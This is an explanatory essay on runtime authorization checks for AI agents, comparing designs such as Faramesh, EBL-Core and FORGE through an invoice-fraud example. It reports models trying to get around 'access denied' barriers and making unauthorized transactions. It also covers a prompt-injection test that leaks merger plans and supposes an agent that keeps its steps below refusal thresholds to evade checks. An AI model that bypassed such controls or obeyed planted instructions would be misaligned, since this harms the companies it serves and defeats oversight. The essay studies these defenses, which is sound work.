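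Clustering of this kind changes the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose the 10,000 actions come in 100 batches of 100, and each batch has a 0.1% chance that all its actions are violations and otherwise has none. The expected number of violations is still ten. The chance of any violation falls to about 10%, but if one occurs, the other 99 actions in its batch are violations too. A company paying invoices could then make a hundred payments to the same thief.

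An external check's decision doesn't depend on how often the model errs. If the policy forbids payments to unverified accounts, every payment passes through the check, and the check works correctly, no such payment goes out, whether the agent proposes ten or a thousand.

This result holds only for violations the policy describes, on paths the check covers. Suppose the policy describes 90% of the forbidden actions in the original example, and 95% of those go through the check. The check then blocks 85.5% of the violations, so the company can still expect 1.45 violations, with a 77% chance of at least one. Malka Sprung likewise argues, in a working paper in GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, that a check on 99% of the paths is not complete mediation if the remaining 1% can move money.

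Even this calculation is too optimistic if the agent looks for another route after a refusal, because an unguarded path is then more dangerous than its share of the traffic suggests. OpenAI found this behavior when it tested how its models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" message in a work environment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards.

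### Do the other controls fail "structurally"?

Fatmi claims that observability tools, gateways, protocols and guardrails fail "structurally" to enforce authorization when an action executes, meaning that improving them would not help. Part of this is plainly true, because logs, training and instructions can't block a payment that the model has already proposed. Sprung writes, more carefully, that behavioral controls reduce risk but don't change which part of the system holds the authority to act.

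The claim is wrong about access control, which Fatmi also considers inadequate. An agent without permission to make payments can't make them, and that guarantee is as structural as any he offers. He objects that access control doesn't check individual actions. That is true of a password alone, but a bank account with an approved-payee list checks the payee of each payment.

Anthropic's classifier blocks tool calls, so it doesn't fit his description of guardrails as constraints on text. The earlier defenses also aren't all probabilistic. PYMNTS describes a Microsoft approach called FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent system to prevent prompt injection deterministically.

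A control can prevent a lot of harm even if it doesn't authorize actions. OpenAI's confirmation policy is an instruction that can't block any action, but Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% with it. A company should keep such an instruction even though it doesn't meet the definition of execution governance.

Fatmi's own boundary also assumes that the services that execute actions follow its decisions. If the payment service accepts requests that never passed through the boundary, those decisions are only advisory. Kaptein and colleagues are more open about this. They distinguish voluntary compliance, in which an agent consults the policy engine but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, in which no action can run without the engine's decision, and they accept only the second as a guarantee. They also admit that an agent able to run its own code might escape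 the environment the engine controls. In Kyvvu's product, as they describe it, agents call the engine before each step, so the protection depends on whether something forces them to make the call. "Structural" therefore fairly describes the design, but a company still has to check whether its own installation matches it.

### Harm within the rules

An authorization check can show that the policy permits an action, but not that the action is wise. The agent that buys printer paper could order 400 boxes instead of 20, or pay a genuine invoice for paper that never arrived. Either payment could pass the check if it was under the limit and went to a verified account. The company could write a rule against either mistake, but only if someone anticipated it.

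The policy can also be wrong. Sprung observes that a deterministic engine makes its errors consistently, while a model may not, so one omitted exception can produce the same bad decision across thousands of cases. A discriminatory lending rule is still discriminatory when a bank enforces it perfectly. Model errors can also enter through the request. If the model misreads a document, the check may apply the policy correctly to a false fact.

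A model that works against its controls is harder to govern. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan their actions around the check, which they call reasonable for current agents but fragile. An agent with a long memory, access to its own policy scores and a goal that conflicts with the rules could learn to keep every step below the threshold for refusal. Adding rules would help less against such an agent than against one that only makes mistakes. Good alignment therefore remains necessary even with an external check, and it matters more as the agent's permissions grow.

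The most useful control depends largely on whether anyone can describe the harm in advance. Execution governance suits payments well, because a company can state who may receive money, how much, and on whose approval. It is a poor fit for a customer-service agent that gives subtly bad advice, because the harm is in the text, so the company has to rely mostly on training and filters. For the supplier's invoice, training and instructions make the agent more likely to ask before paying, and the permission limit caps the loss on a single payment at €50,000. The rule about unverified accounts holds the payment even if the agent never asks. If the thief finds a method that the rule doesn't cover, monitoring may help the company discover it and write a better rule, though probably after losing some money.

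## How does a check before each action work?

A rule against paying unverified accounts stops the €48,000 payment only if software can find the account number in the agent's tool call, learn whether an employee has verified that account, and hold the money until it has an answer. Published designs for such a check differ in detail but follow much the same sequence:

1. The control rewrites the agent's tool call as a canonical action, which is a proposed action in one standard form.
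2. It gathers the facts that the policy depends on and notes the source of each.
3. It judges the action and the facts against the policy.
4. It permits the action, denies it or refers it to a person.
5. If it permits the action, it issues an execution grant, a short-lived permission for that exact action.
6. The service that performs the action checks the grant and the current facts again, then executes the action.
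7. The control stores a decision record.

Two of the most detailed designs are Faramesh, by Fatmi, and EBL-Core, a specification by Wu and colleagues. Both come from vendors that have run only small tests so far, so they are better evidence of what a check needs than of how well one works.

### Putting the action in a standard form

An agent may word the same payment differently each time. One tool call might "transfer" 48000, and the next might "pay" EUR 48,000.00 with the fields in another order. A rule written for the first version could miss the second. Faramesh therefore converts every proposal into a canonical action with seven fields. With invented details, the invoice payment might look like this:

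| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Actor | Invoice agent, on behalf of the accounts office |
| Target | The bank's payment service |
| Operation | Pay |
| Resource | The company's main account |
| Parameters | €48,000.00; recipient account ending 7731; invoice 2071 |
| Blast radius | One payment |
| Context | Live system, not a test |

"Blast radius" means how much the action could affect. Fatmi leaves out the agent's reasons for the payment, because they vary from run to run and have no authority. The software then computes a hash of the canonical action. Two tool calls with the same meaning should produce the same hash, and a change to the account or the amount should produce a different one.

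A fixed program can reorder fields and use a list of synonyms to replace "transfer" with "pay". Fatmi also claims that the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" would produce the same canonical action as a structured tool call. This is harder to believe, because interpreting free text usually takes a language model, whose interpretation of the same sentence may vary from one run to the next. Number formats can also be ambiguous, since "48.000" means forty-eight thousand in Germany and forty-eight in Britain. A company can avoid most of these problems by accepting only structured tool calls with a fixed number format.

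Wu and colleagues also require the action to be complete, meaning that every value affecting the outcome is settled before the check. "Pay the account in the supplier's latest email" would not qualify, since a new email could arrive after the check. In their example of a digital currency transfer, the action must include even the maximum fee.

The actor field needs care when one agent works for another. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026), writing from a Kamiwaza company address, criticizes existing policy engines for looking only at the most recent caller. He proposes recording the whole chain of delegation and giving the last agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds. If an office manager who may pay up to €20,000 delegates to an agent with a €50,000 limit, the agent can pay up to €20,000 on the manager's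 behalf.

### Gathering facts and their sources

The canonical action contains an account number but doesn't show whose account it is. That has to come from somewhere else, and some sources deserve more trust than others. Malka Sprung's working paper for GOLDAi distinguishes facts that someone asserted, facts that software retrieved, calculated or inferred, and facts that a person confirmed. For the invoice, the control might have these:

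| Fact | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's new account ends in 7731 | Email | Asserted |
| The supplier's account on file ends in 2210 | Supplier register | Retrieved |
| The delivered goods cost €48,000 (1,200 items at €40) | Delivery note and price list | Calculated |
| The invoice asks for €48,000 | Scanned invoice, read by a model | Inferred |
| Account 2210 belongs to the supplier | Employee's phone call in March | Human-confirmed |

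Nothing in the table confirms that account 7731 belongs to the supplier. The agent may call it "the supplier's new account," but the label still shows that the claim came from an email. In GOLDAi's implementation, a fact that only an agent asserts can't by itself justify a consequential action.

Missing facts are easy to overlook when the surrounding text is fluent. In *Context Is Not Authority*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a trading agent that writes "backtest results suggest..." when the required test evidence is missing. Some of the authors work at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the company OpenAsk. Their design, SAGE-Fin, records each missing or outdated item as a "coverage debt," so the gap stays visible. The lack of any verification for account 7731 would be such a debt.

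### Faramesh's decision function

Fatmi writes the decision as a function with three inputs and three possible results:

B(A, P, S) → {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}

A is the canonical action, P is the policy, and S is the state of the system, including the money already spent and any approvals people have given. The action may run only if the result is PERMIT. DENY ends the attempt. DEFER suspends the action until something changes, such as an employee answering a request for approval.

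An employee's approval changes S, and the control then evaluates the same action again rather than releasing the payment directly. If, for example, the finance director lowers the limit to €40,000 while the request is waiting, the control blocks the €48,000 payment despite the approval.

### EBL-Core's decision function

EBL-Core splits these inputs more finely:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

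| Input | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Root policy | Version 4, from the finance director |
| P | Operational policy | Version 12, from the accounts office |
| I | Trusted record of what someone authorized | Pay suppliers' invoices until December 31 |
| x | One complete canonical action | Pay €48,000 to account 7731 for invoice 2071 |
| Ev | Evidence | Purchase order, delivery note, account verifications |
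| Ctx | Relevant circumstances | Invoice unpaid; enough money in the account |
| t | Time of the decision | October 7, 09:14 |

The check returns a decision d (either ALLOW or DENY), a reason r, and a derivation π. The derivation gives the steps from the inputs to the decision so that another program can verify them.

The root policy contains rules that nobody in daily operations may override. The operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any. Wu and colleagues express this as

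Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅),

where ∅ means that there is no operational policy. In other words, every action allowed under both policies must also be allowed under the root policy alone. In their digital-currency example, the root policy permits transfers of up to 10,000 units and the operational policy up to 9,000. A transfer of 9,500 would pass the root limit and fail the operational one. Operational staff could lower the limit further but could not raise it to 11,000.

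Each policy also creates evidence obligations, which require someone to establish certain facts before the action can run. An obligation specifies which sources count, how recent the evidence must be, and what to do when sources conflict. Its status can be valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only a valid status satisfies it. The other four all lead to refusal, but staff can use the specific status to see what to fix. For example, an employee can renew an expired verification with a phone call, while conflicting records may need an investigation.

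### Why the payment is within the limit but still refused

A short policy for the company's agent could read as follows.

**Root policy, version 4**

- R1. No payment may exceed €50,000.
- R2. An employee must have verified the recipient's account in the past 12 months by calling the supplier on a number already on file.

**Operational policy, version 12**

- O1. The invoice must match a purchase order and a delivery.
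- O2. The company must not have paid the invoice already.

The proposed payment satisfies R1, because €48,000 is less than €50,000. It also satisfies O1 and O2, because the invoice is genuine and unpaid. It fails R2, because no employee has verified account 7731. The email doesn't count as verification, since R2 accepts only a phone call to a known number. A payment must satisfy every rule, so passing the other three isn't enough.

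The designs handle the failure differently:

| Design | Possible results | Result for account 7731 |
|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | Permit, defer, deny | Defer until an employee has called the supplier |
| EBL-Core | Allow, deny | Deny, then evaluate again if new evidence arrives |
| GOLDAi's determination layer | Permit, permit with conditions, deny, refer | Refer to an authorized employee |
| Tallam's five-plane architecture | Allow or deny, or else pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back | Escalate or defer |

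All of these keep the money in the account for now. The longer lists save work because a referral sends the case straight to someone who can resolve it, while a company using EBL-Core has to build that step around the check. Modification is riskier than referral. If the control replaced account 7731 with the account on file, it would create a payment nobody had proposed. Under EBL-Core's rules, the altered payment would be a new action and need its own evaluation.

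An employee calls the supplier and learns that it has not changed banks. The agent proposes the payment again, but to account 2210, which an employee verified in March. This is a different canonical action, so the control checks it from the start and finds that it satisfies all four rules. If the supplier had confirmed the new account, the employee would have recorded the verification, and the control would have evaluated the original payment again with that evidence.

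### Can existing policy languages express these rules?

Companies already write authorization rules in specialized languages. Amazon's Cedar describes a request by its principal, action, resource and context, and denies any request that no rule permits. Open Policy Agent evaluates rules written in its language, Rego, against structured data and keeps those rules separate from the application's code. XACML, an older standard, defines both a policy language and the components of an authorization system.

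The invoice rules could easily be written in Cedar, with the amount and the verification status supplied in the context. Fatmi's description of Cedar as working with "static principals, actions, and resources" omits the context, which most of the invoice rules would use. Wu and colleagues accept that a company could write both of EBL-Core's policies in Cedar, Rego or XACML.

Existing engines can return more than allow or deny, although Tallam claims otherwise as part of a broader case against them. According to Wu and colleagues, Rego can return structured decisions, and XACML has separate results for requests that no policy covers and requests that it can't evaluate. XACML can also attach obligations to a decision. Tallam's practical advice is more moderate and is to keep an existing language for judging each request and build the missing functions around it.

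A policy language evaluates the facts it receives. Someone still has to establish those facts, turn a decision into a permission that works only once, and make the bank or payment service refuse requests that lack that permission. Most of the engineering in Faramesh and EBL-Core concerns these tasks.

### From a decision to a usable grant

EBL-Core separates the decision from the power to act on it. After a decision, the control creates an Execution Release Contract, which records the action, the policy versions, the evidence, the decision and the period for which the decision is valid. The contract can't move money, but a separate component may then issue a grant that can. A denial also produces a contract, but no component may issue a grant from it. The company can therefore give an auditor the contract without also giving them the ability to pay the supplier.

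The grant for the corrected payment covers €48,000 to account 2210 for invoice 2071, and might expire after ten minutes. If someone changes the account to 7731, the hash no longer matches and the payment service refuses the grant. The same happens if the amount changes to €49,000 or €47,000. A general permission to pay up to €50,000 would have allowed all of these changes.

Wu and colleagues call the use of a grant "redemption". At redemption, the payment service checks that the action, policy versions, evidence and circumstances are unchanged, and that the grant has not expired, been used or been revoked. If the accounts office publishes version 13 of its policy in those ten minutes, the grant lapses even if the new version only corrects a spelling mistake. A grant could also lapse if the recorded circumstances include the exact balance of a busy account, because any other payment would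 change it. Recording only that the account holds enough money would probably avoid most of these failures.

The final check, marking the grant as used and the payment itself must happen as a single indivisible step. Otherwise an employee could withdraw an account's verification between the check and the payment. Wu and colleagues leave the method to whoever builds the system. Their demonstration runs in one program's memory, where a simple lock is enough. A real payment involves the company's computers and the bank's, and the connection between them can fail partway through. Making the step indivisible would then probably require the bank to cooperate, for example by checking the grant or rejecting a second payment with the same reference.

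### Stale approvals and duplicate requests

An approval that was correct when given can be wrong by the time an agent uses it. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that uses an outdated snapshot of a customer's portfolio to calculate how much the customer can borrow. Stale account information was one of three failures they documented at a digital-asset platform. They also describe, only as an illustration, a trading system that sets money aside for an order and later treats the reservation as permission to send the order, although nobody has checked the latest price. A similar mistake could happen in an accounts office if someone took a manager's approval of a purchase order as approval of the payment.

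SAGE-Fin addresses this by giving its permissions different types. A permission to send a customer a message can't authorize a trade, and a record that a step is complete can't authorize anything. The system also rechecks each permission when something tries to use it, much as EBL-Core does.

Fatmi likewise gives each permission a period of validity and lets an operator revoke it. Revocation can't undo a completed payment. If a revocation and a payment request arrive almost together, EBL-Core requires the system to put them in a definite order. The revocation stops the payment only if it comes first.

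A harness may also send the same request twice, for example when a bank pays an invoice but loses the connection before it can confirm the payment. Faramesh prevents a second payment by marking the hash of the canonical action as used. This works for the invoice because the invoice number is part of the action. But if a company pays the same rent to the same account every month, and the action doesn't include a month or an invoice number, the control would block the second month's rent as a duplicate unless the policy explicitly allowed repeats.

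EBL-Core limits each grant to one use, but an agent could request two grants for the same invoice. If the control evaluates both requests before the company has paid, both satisfy O2. The second check prevents a duplicate payment if the recorded circumstances include whether the company has paid the invoice, because the first payment changes those circumstances and the second grant no longer works.

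### What the record contains

The company now has two decisions about invoice 2071:

| Time | Recipient | Policy versions | Decision | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Account 7731 | 4 and 12 | Deny | R2: no verification | No payment |
| 10:02 | Account 2210 | 4 and 12 | Permit | All rules satisfied | Paid at 10:03 |

A Faramesh record contains a sequence number, the hashes of the action and the system's state, the policy version, the decision, the time and the hash of the previous record. Fatmi deliberately leaves out what happened after the decision, so the log can show that the control permitted a payment but not whether the bank made it.

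He also claims that an investigator can repeat a decision using only the record. This can't be right for the short form, because nobody can recover an account number or a supplier register from a hash. The company must also keep the original action, policy and facts, and can then use the hashes to check whether anyone has altered them.

Sprung asks for a fuller record that includes the source of each important fact, the rules applied, the action attempted and the action completed. If an employee overrides the control, the record must include who did it and why. It must also separate any explanation written by a model from the rules that produced the decision. A model's explanation might give "suspected fraud" as the reason for the first refusal when the actual reason was a missing phone call.

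### What makes the check binding

The check does not protect the company if the agent can pay the supplier another way, so enforcement first requires that the agent have no password, key or token that reaches the bank directly. Fatmi suggests that the control release payment credentials only after it permits an action, and only for that action. He also describes another check, made by the service that executes the action, which he treats as optional in one passage and mandatory in others. Making it mandatory is safer, because a stolen credential is then useless without a matching grant.

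Where the check runs affects its speed and how easily it can be tampered with. Fatmi offers a version that runs inside the agent's own software, which is fast but depends on nobody tampering with the computer that the check and the agent share. A separate service between the agent and the bank is harder for the agent to interfere with.

The second condition is complete mediation. Sprung's list of possible paths to a payment includes databases, overnight batch jobs, connections to suppliers' systems, software that imitates a person using a screen, and people. An agent that can't pay account 7731 might ask an accounts clerk for an urgent transfer, and the clerk might have access to the bank's website. For complete coverage, a company has to apply the same rule to the clerk or prevent the agent from making such requests.

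Sprung recommends that examiners try to get around the control instead of relying on a diagram of it. They should test direct calls to the bank, inherited passwords, repeated requests and attempts to use a permission for a different account. They should also compare authorized payments with completed ones. A payment on the bank statement without a matching grant shows that the control can still be bypassed, but this comparison finds the problem only after the money has left.

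### Repeatable decisions can still be wrong

Faramesh and EBL-Core both require deterministic decisions, which an auditor can reproduce. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues forbid the control from using a clock, a network or a model during evaluation. Any relevant information, including the time, must be among the inputs.

Sprung points out that this makes a decision reproducible but not necessarily correct. Turning a rule into code requires interpretation, which can be wrong. R1, for example, doesn't specify whether the €50,000 limit includes sales tax. An invoice for €45,000 plus 20% tax totals €54,000, which exceeds the limit only if tax is included.

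False information causes a different kind of error. Suppose the employee calls the phone number in the thief's email instead of the one on file, then records the account as verified. The evidence now has a valid status, so the control permits the theft. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "valid" in EBL-Core means that the evidence meets the stated requirements, not that it is true. The same limit applies to the instruction behind the payment. If someone selected the wrong supplier at the start, the control can prevent a later change of recipient but can't detect the original mistake.

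Determinism does make such errors easier to find and correct. If the company discovers that it misread the tax rule, it can run past payments through the corrected policy and list the decisions that would have been different. Fatmi calls this replay, and it doesn't require running the agent or making any payments again. It identifies mistaken refusals as well as mistaken payments. Sprung also recommends that two people approve important changes to the rules and that the bank test unusual cases in advance, because replay only helps after someone has discovered an error.

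Some decisions, such as whether a response to a customer's complaint is proportionate, cannot be written as rules the way a filing deadline or an approval limit can. Sprung would refer such cases to people but does not say what share of a bank's decisions they represent. That share largely determines how much work a control would save, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### The cost of refusing legitimate actions

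Most suppliers that report a new bank account really have changed banks, and R2 delays their payments too. Suppose a company pays 100 new or changed accounts each month, one of them belongs to a thief, and each verification call takes 15 minutes. The calls take 25 hours a month. This is worthwhile if it prevents a €48,000 theft, but if the payments are €40 refunds, the same 25 hours save only €40.

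Failing closed also reduces availability. Tallam's architecture has one component that decides and four that enforce the decision, covering the network, identity, devices and data. An action can proceed only if every component it involves has completed its step. If an action needs all five, and each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently, the whole system works about 99.5% of the time, which leaves about three and a half hours of refused actions in a 30-day month. Those refusals could matter a great deal if the agent is paying wages, though they would matter little if it is ordering office supplies.

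Sprung would stop uncertain actions only if they are consequential, such as restricting a customer or affecting private information. Low-risk tasks that change nothing would continue. Banks should also prepare for outages and measure wrongful approvals, wrongful refusals, waiting times and differences in how customers fare. Referring everything to people isn't a complete solution, because an overloaded review team also causes delays.

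This is more sensible than refusing every uncertain request, but Sprung's two categories don't clearly cover the many actions that change something and are still easy to reverse, such as adding a note to a supplier's record. The approach is also untested in GOLDAi's own service, which uses only the strictest setting. Under that setting, only an authenticated person can complete a consequential action.

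Reversibility is probably the best guide for the actions in between. Tallam lists rollback, which undoes an action's effect, as one way a control can intervene. Rollback suits a wrong entry in the supplier register, as long as no payment relies on the entry before it is corrected. It is much less useful for €48,000 that a thief has already withdrawn, and delaying that payment by a few hours would usually do less harm than losing the money.

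## Can action checks catch harm done by a sequence?

The rules applied to invoice 2071 check one payment at a time. Suppose the same supplier sends five invoices in a week, each for €48,000 and each matching an order and a delivery. Every payment is under the €50,000 limit and goes to a verified account, so the check permits all five and the supplier receives €240,000. That may be ordinary business, but if the finance director has to approve anything over €100,000 a week to one supplier, the agent has broken that rule, even though each payment is below the weekly threshold.

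Confidential information raises the same problem. An agent at a bank may have permission to read files on a planned merger, because it helps the deal team, and to send outside email, because it arranges meetings. It could then read the merger files and email a summary to an outsider, with permission for both steps. A check before the last payment or the email could prevent the harm, but only if it takes the earlier steps into account.

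### Writing rules about a path

The policy function in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, π(A, P, s\*, Σ), allows for this, because the steps already taken are one of its inputs. For the merger file, the inputs and the result would be:

| Term | Meaning | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent and its registered details, such as its purpose and owner | Deal-team assistant |
| P | The path so far, with the type, input and output of each completed step | Read the merger file |
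| s\* | The proposed action, which has a type and an input but no output yet | Email a summary to an outside address |
| Σ | Facts the organization keeps about all its agents | This agent has read data of the highest sensitivity |
| Result | The probability that the action would violate the policy | 1 |

Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of s\*, so it gives the outside email a score of 0 regardless of what the agent read a minute earlier.

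A policy for the weekly limit needs two numbers. Let *x* be the proposed payment and *T* the total that all the company's agents have paid this supplier in the past seven days, which comes from Σ. Then

π_weekly = 1 if T + x > €100,000 and the finance director has not approved it, and 0 otherwise.

The first two payments bring the total to €96,000 and pass. The third would bring it to €144,000, so the control blocks it until the director approves it.

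For the email, Kaptein and colleagues give every data source a sensitivity level and propose

π_email = σ_max / σ_ceiling if s\* sends data outside, and 0 otherwise,

where σ_max is the highest level the agent has read and σ_ceiling is the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, an outside email scores 1 after the agent has read a merger file at level 4, and 0.25 if it has read nothing more sensitive than a price list at level 1. The company decides which scores lead to a refusal.

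Neither policy has to search the whole path each time, because a running total and a highest level are enough. Fatmi's decision function has no separate term for the path, but its system state includes the money already spent, so it could enforce the weekly limit too. Checks on actions and checks on sequences therefore differ mostly in which facts they receive.

Action checks can't enforce some rules, even with a perfect history. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor that can only stop an execution can enforce exactly the safety properties. A safety property is a rule that a sequence breaks at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. The weekly limit is a safety property, but "every valid invoice must eventually get paid" is not, because stopping an agent can't make it pay.

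### Keeping the total honest

A cumulative limit is easy to get around if it resets at a fixed time. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, blocks any request that would take the day's spending over a daily budget. If a €100,000 budget resets at midnight, an agent can pay €96,000 just before midnight and another €96,000 just after. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by using rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, which also limit how much a thief can take in small daily amounts.

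If five payment requests arrive within the same second, all of them may pass because each is checked while the total is still zero. *AESP* avoids this by checking the total and reserving the amount in one step, with no other request processed in between.

The company also has to decide how to group the payments it adds up. A total for each agent misses a theft split among five agents that make one payment each, and a total for each supplier misses a thief who uses five supplier names. Using several totals catches more of these cases but also delays more legitimate purchases.

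### Following the confidential data

The email policy is crude because once the agent has read the merger file, every outside email scores 1, including a restaurant booking. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, try to be more precise with FORGE, a system that keeps a graph linking every message, tool call and result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. One of their rules blocks any outside email that depends, even indirectly, on both untrusted material and sensitive data.

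In a test of FORGE, an agent had to summarize an outside document that contained hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an attacker. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them, and all five harmless emails in the same test still went out. Five trials is a small sample, but FORGE's mechanism doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

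The graph has limited precision because nobody can tell which parts of its input a model used, so Palumbo and colleagues treat each output as dependent on all of it. A restaurant booking written in the same conversation as the merger summary therefore counts as influenced by the merger file. The graph helps more when the work is spread over separate conversations or agents. The rule also applies only when untrusted material is involved, so it would allow an agent that had read only internal files to email them to the wrong client by mistake.

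### A risk budget for many agents

A score such as 0.25 raises the question of how much risk the company will accept overall. Kaptein and colleagues first combine the policies that apply to an action:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j),

where π_j is the score from policy *j*. If one policy gives 0.1 and another 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. They then add up the expected scores at the final step of every task across all agents and require the sum to stay within a budget, B. A budget of 0.1 means that the company accepts an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. A hundred tasks with a score of 0.001 each would use it up, and so would two tasks with scores of 0.05. Blocking everything keeps the sum at zero but gets no work done, so the aim is to complete as much useful work as the budget allows. Kaptein and colleagues leave open which tasks to stop when the budget runs out.

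The arithmetic works only if the scores are real probabilities, meaning that about 25% of the actions with a score of 0.25 turn out to be violations. The email score is a ratio of two sensitivity labels, and there is no reason to expect it to match how often violations occur. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem and admit that Kyvvu's product treats its scores as measures of severity. Calibrating them would take many past cases in which someone had judged whether a violation occurred, and rare violations would require even more. If the true rate is one in a thousand, a company could examine 3,000 cases and still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

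The formula for combining policies can also overstate risk. If twenty policies each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, which is enough to block the action even though no single policy would. If several of those policies respond to the same feature, such as an outside recipient, the formula counts the same concern more than once.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) measures risk in money instead, which is easier to check against what happened. It simulates 50 purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, at a company willing to risk $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. When a supplier's price alert prompts all of them to buy at once, each order is within its cap. The proposed control charges every order to a shared budget before it goes out. The company usually recovers about three-quarters of an order's value but loses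 more than 52% one time in twenty, so the control charges 52%. An order of $48,000 uses $24,960 of the budget, so the control permits ten such orders and refuses the eleventh.

With individual caps alone, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents the factor was 48, in large part because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew twentyfold. The shared budget kept losses within the tolerance in every run, but it let through only 14% of the orders in the rush and could also delay routine orders afterward until the budget renewed.

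These results depend on correct charges. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When the event that set off the buying also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the account still showed a safe balance. Agents are especially prone to failing together. In public benchmark data, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that, on average, a single planted instruction led to the same outside effect in 84% of the runs exposed to it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore warns against setting a limit for many agents as if they were independent, and considers two agents built on different models safer than two built on the same one.

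### Delegation and information barriers

When an agent delegates work to other agents, their combined spending can exceed the original limit even if each agent stays within it. Tallam's rule for delegation chains stops a helper from making a larger payment than its delegator could, and from keeping a permission after the delegator's has expired, but it doesn't split the delegator's budget among the helpers. If a purchasing agent that can spend €100,000 a week passes the same permission to three helpers, the four of them could spend €400,000 a week.

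The software described in *Concordat* (2026) splits the budget instead. Whatever the helper receives comes out of the first agent's allowance, so they can't spend it twice. The rule is sound, but an early version of the code accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own allowance by giving a helper a negative amount. The developers fixed this in the next version.

Information is harder to keep separate than money. Banks keep information barriers between staff who know about confidential deals and staff who trade, so that nobody trades on secret information. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a hypothetical internal assistant that breaches this barrier by telling the sales and trading desk that a merger will be signed the following Wednesday, even though no data has left the bank and nobody meant to share the information.

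Kaptein and colleagues describe a version with two agents. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each keeps to its own permissions, but the exchange can bring together information that the bank must keep apart. Their policy is

π_barrier = 1 if Σ shows that A has read data from one side of the barrier and s\* involves the other side, and 0 otherwise.

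This works only if agents pass labels along with their work. If a helper reads the deal file and returns a harmless-looking summary, it must also return the file's label. Kaptein and colleagues would have the helper pass back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barrier labels, but they don't settle whether a helper's violation should count against the agent that delegated the work.

*Generative AI on Wall Street* recommends the simpler arrangement of giving each division its own version of the assistant, with access only to that division's data. This is probably safer where a barrier already exists, because there is no shared history to get wrong. It doesn't help an agent that has to work with both divisions.

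### Agents that comply and a lender that discriminates

Some harms appear only in totals across many people. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) gives an example from lending. The three researchers work at the research laboratory of the bank Santander but write in their own names.

Their model has two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has little credit history, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each lending component lowers an applicant's score to allow for this:

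score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ measures the component's caution. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60, λ is 0.3, and the uncertainties are 0.30 and 0.65, the values in the paper's simulation. Their scores are 0.51 and 0.405. With a threshold of, say, 0.45, the component approves one and refuses the other. The local check requires only that applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision, so every component passes it every time.

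The simulation used 200 components, which all grew more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points, though no local check failed. When a central monitor reduced the authority of some components and corrected the rest as soon as the gap passed 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

This example proves that passing local checks doesn't guarantee an acceptable total, which is all that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues claim for it. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because the components are formulas rather than language models and their growing caution is built into the simulation. A single component with the same formula would also produce a gap, so the example illustrates the problem of checking the wrong thing at least as much as the danger of using many agents. The remedy is also idealized,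 because the monitor measures the exact gap immediately and never puts anyone in the wrong group, and the simulation leaves out the cost to the business.

A control can prevent an excessive payment by refusing it, but in lending, refusing a loan may be the harm. If the approval rates diverge, the lender has to change how it scores applicants, and blocking the next decision won't do that.

### What keeping a history costs

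Checks that depend on shared facts need those facts to be current. Kyvvu's product allows different agents' records to be briefly out of sync, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once. Waiting for all the records to match would be safer but slower. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 microseconds, but the test ran on one machine that kept everything in memory. A real account would also have to save each charge permanently and coordinate between machines.

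The decision is usually quick. Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of less than a millisecond in customer-service tasks. In their email test, however, tasks took 35% to 104% longer, partly because the model kept working after a refusal. A bigger drawback was that agents completed fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a standard test of hidden instructions, adding FORGE to a prompting defense cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A company might accept that drop for merger files but not for restaurant bookings.

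Histories are also sensitive, because a full record of an agent that read the merger file may contain the file itself. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping labels and decisions available for audits and storing the contents under stricter access controls. *ActGov* (2026) describes a check that uses a small set of records extracted from the history rather than the full history. Keeping less protects privacy, but the company can't test a later rule on past cases if the rule depends on a fact it never recorded.

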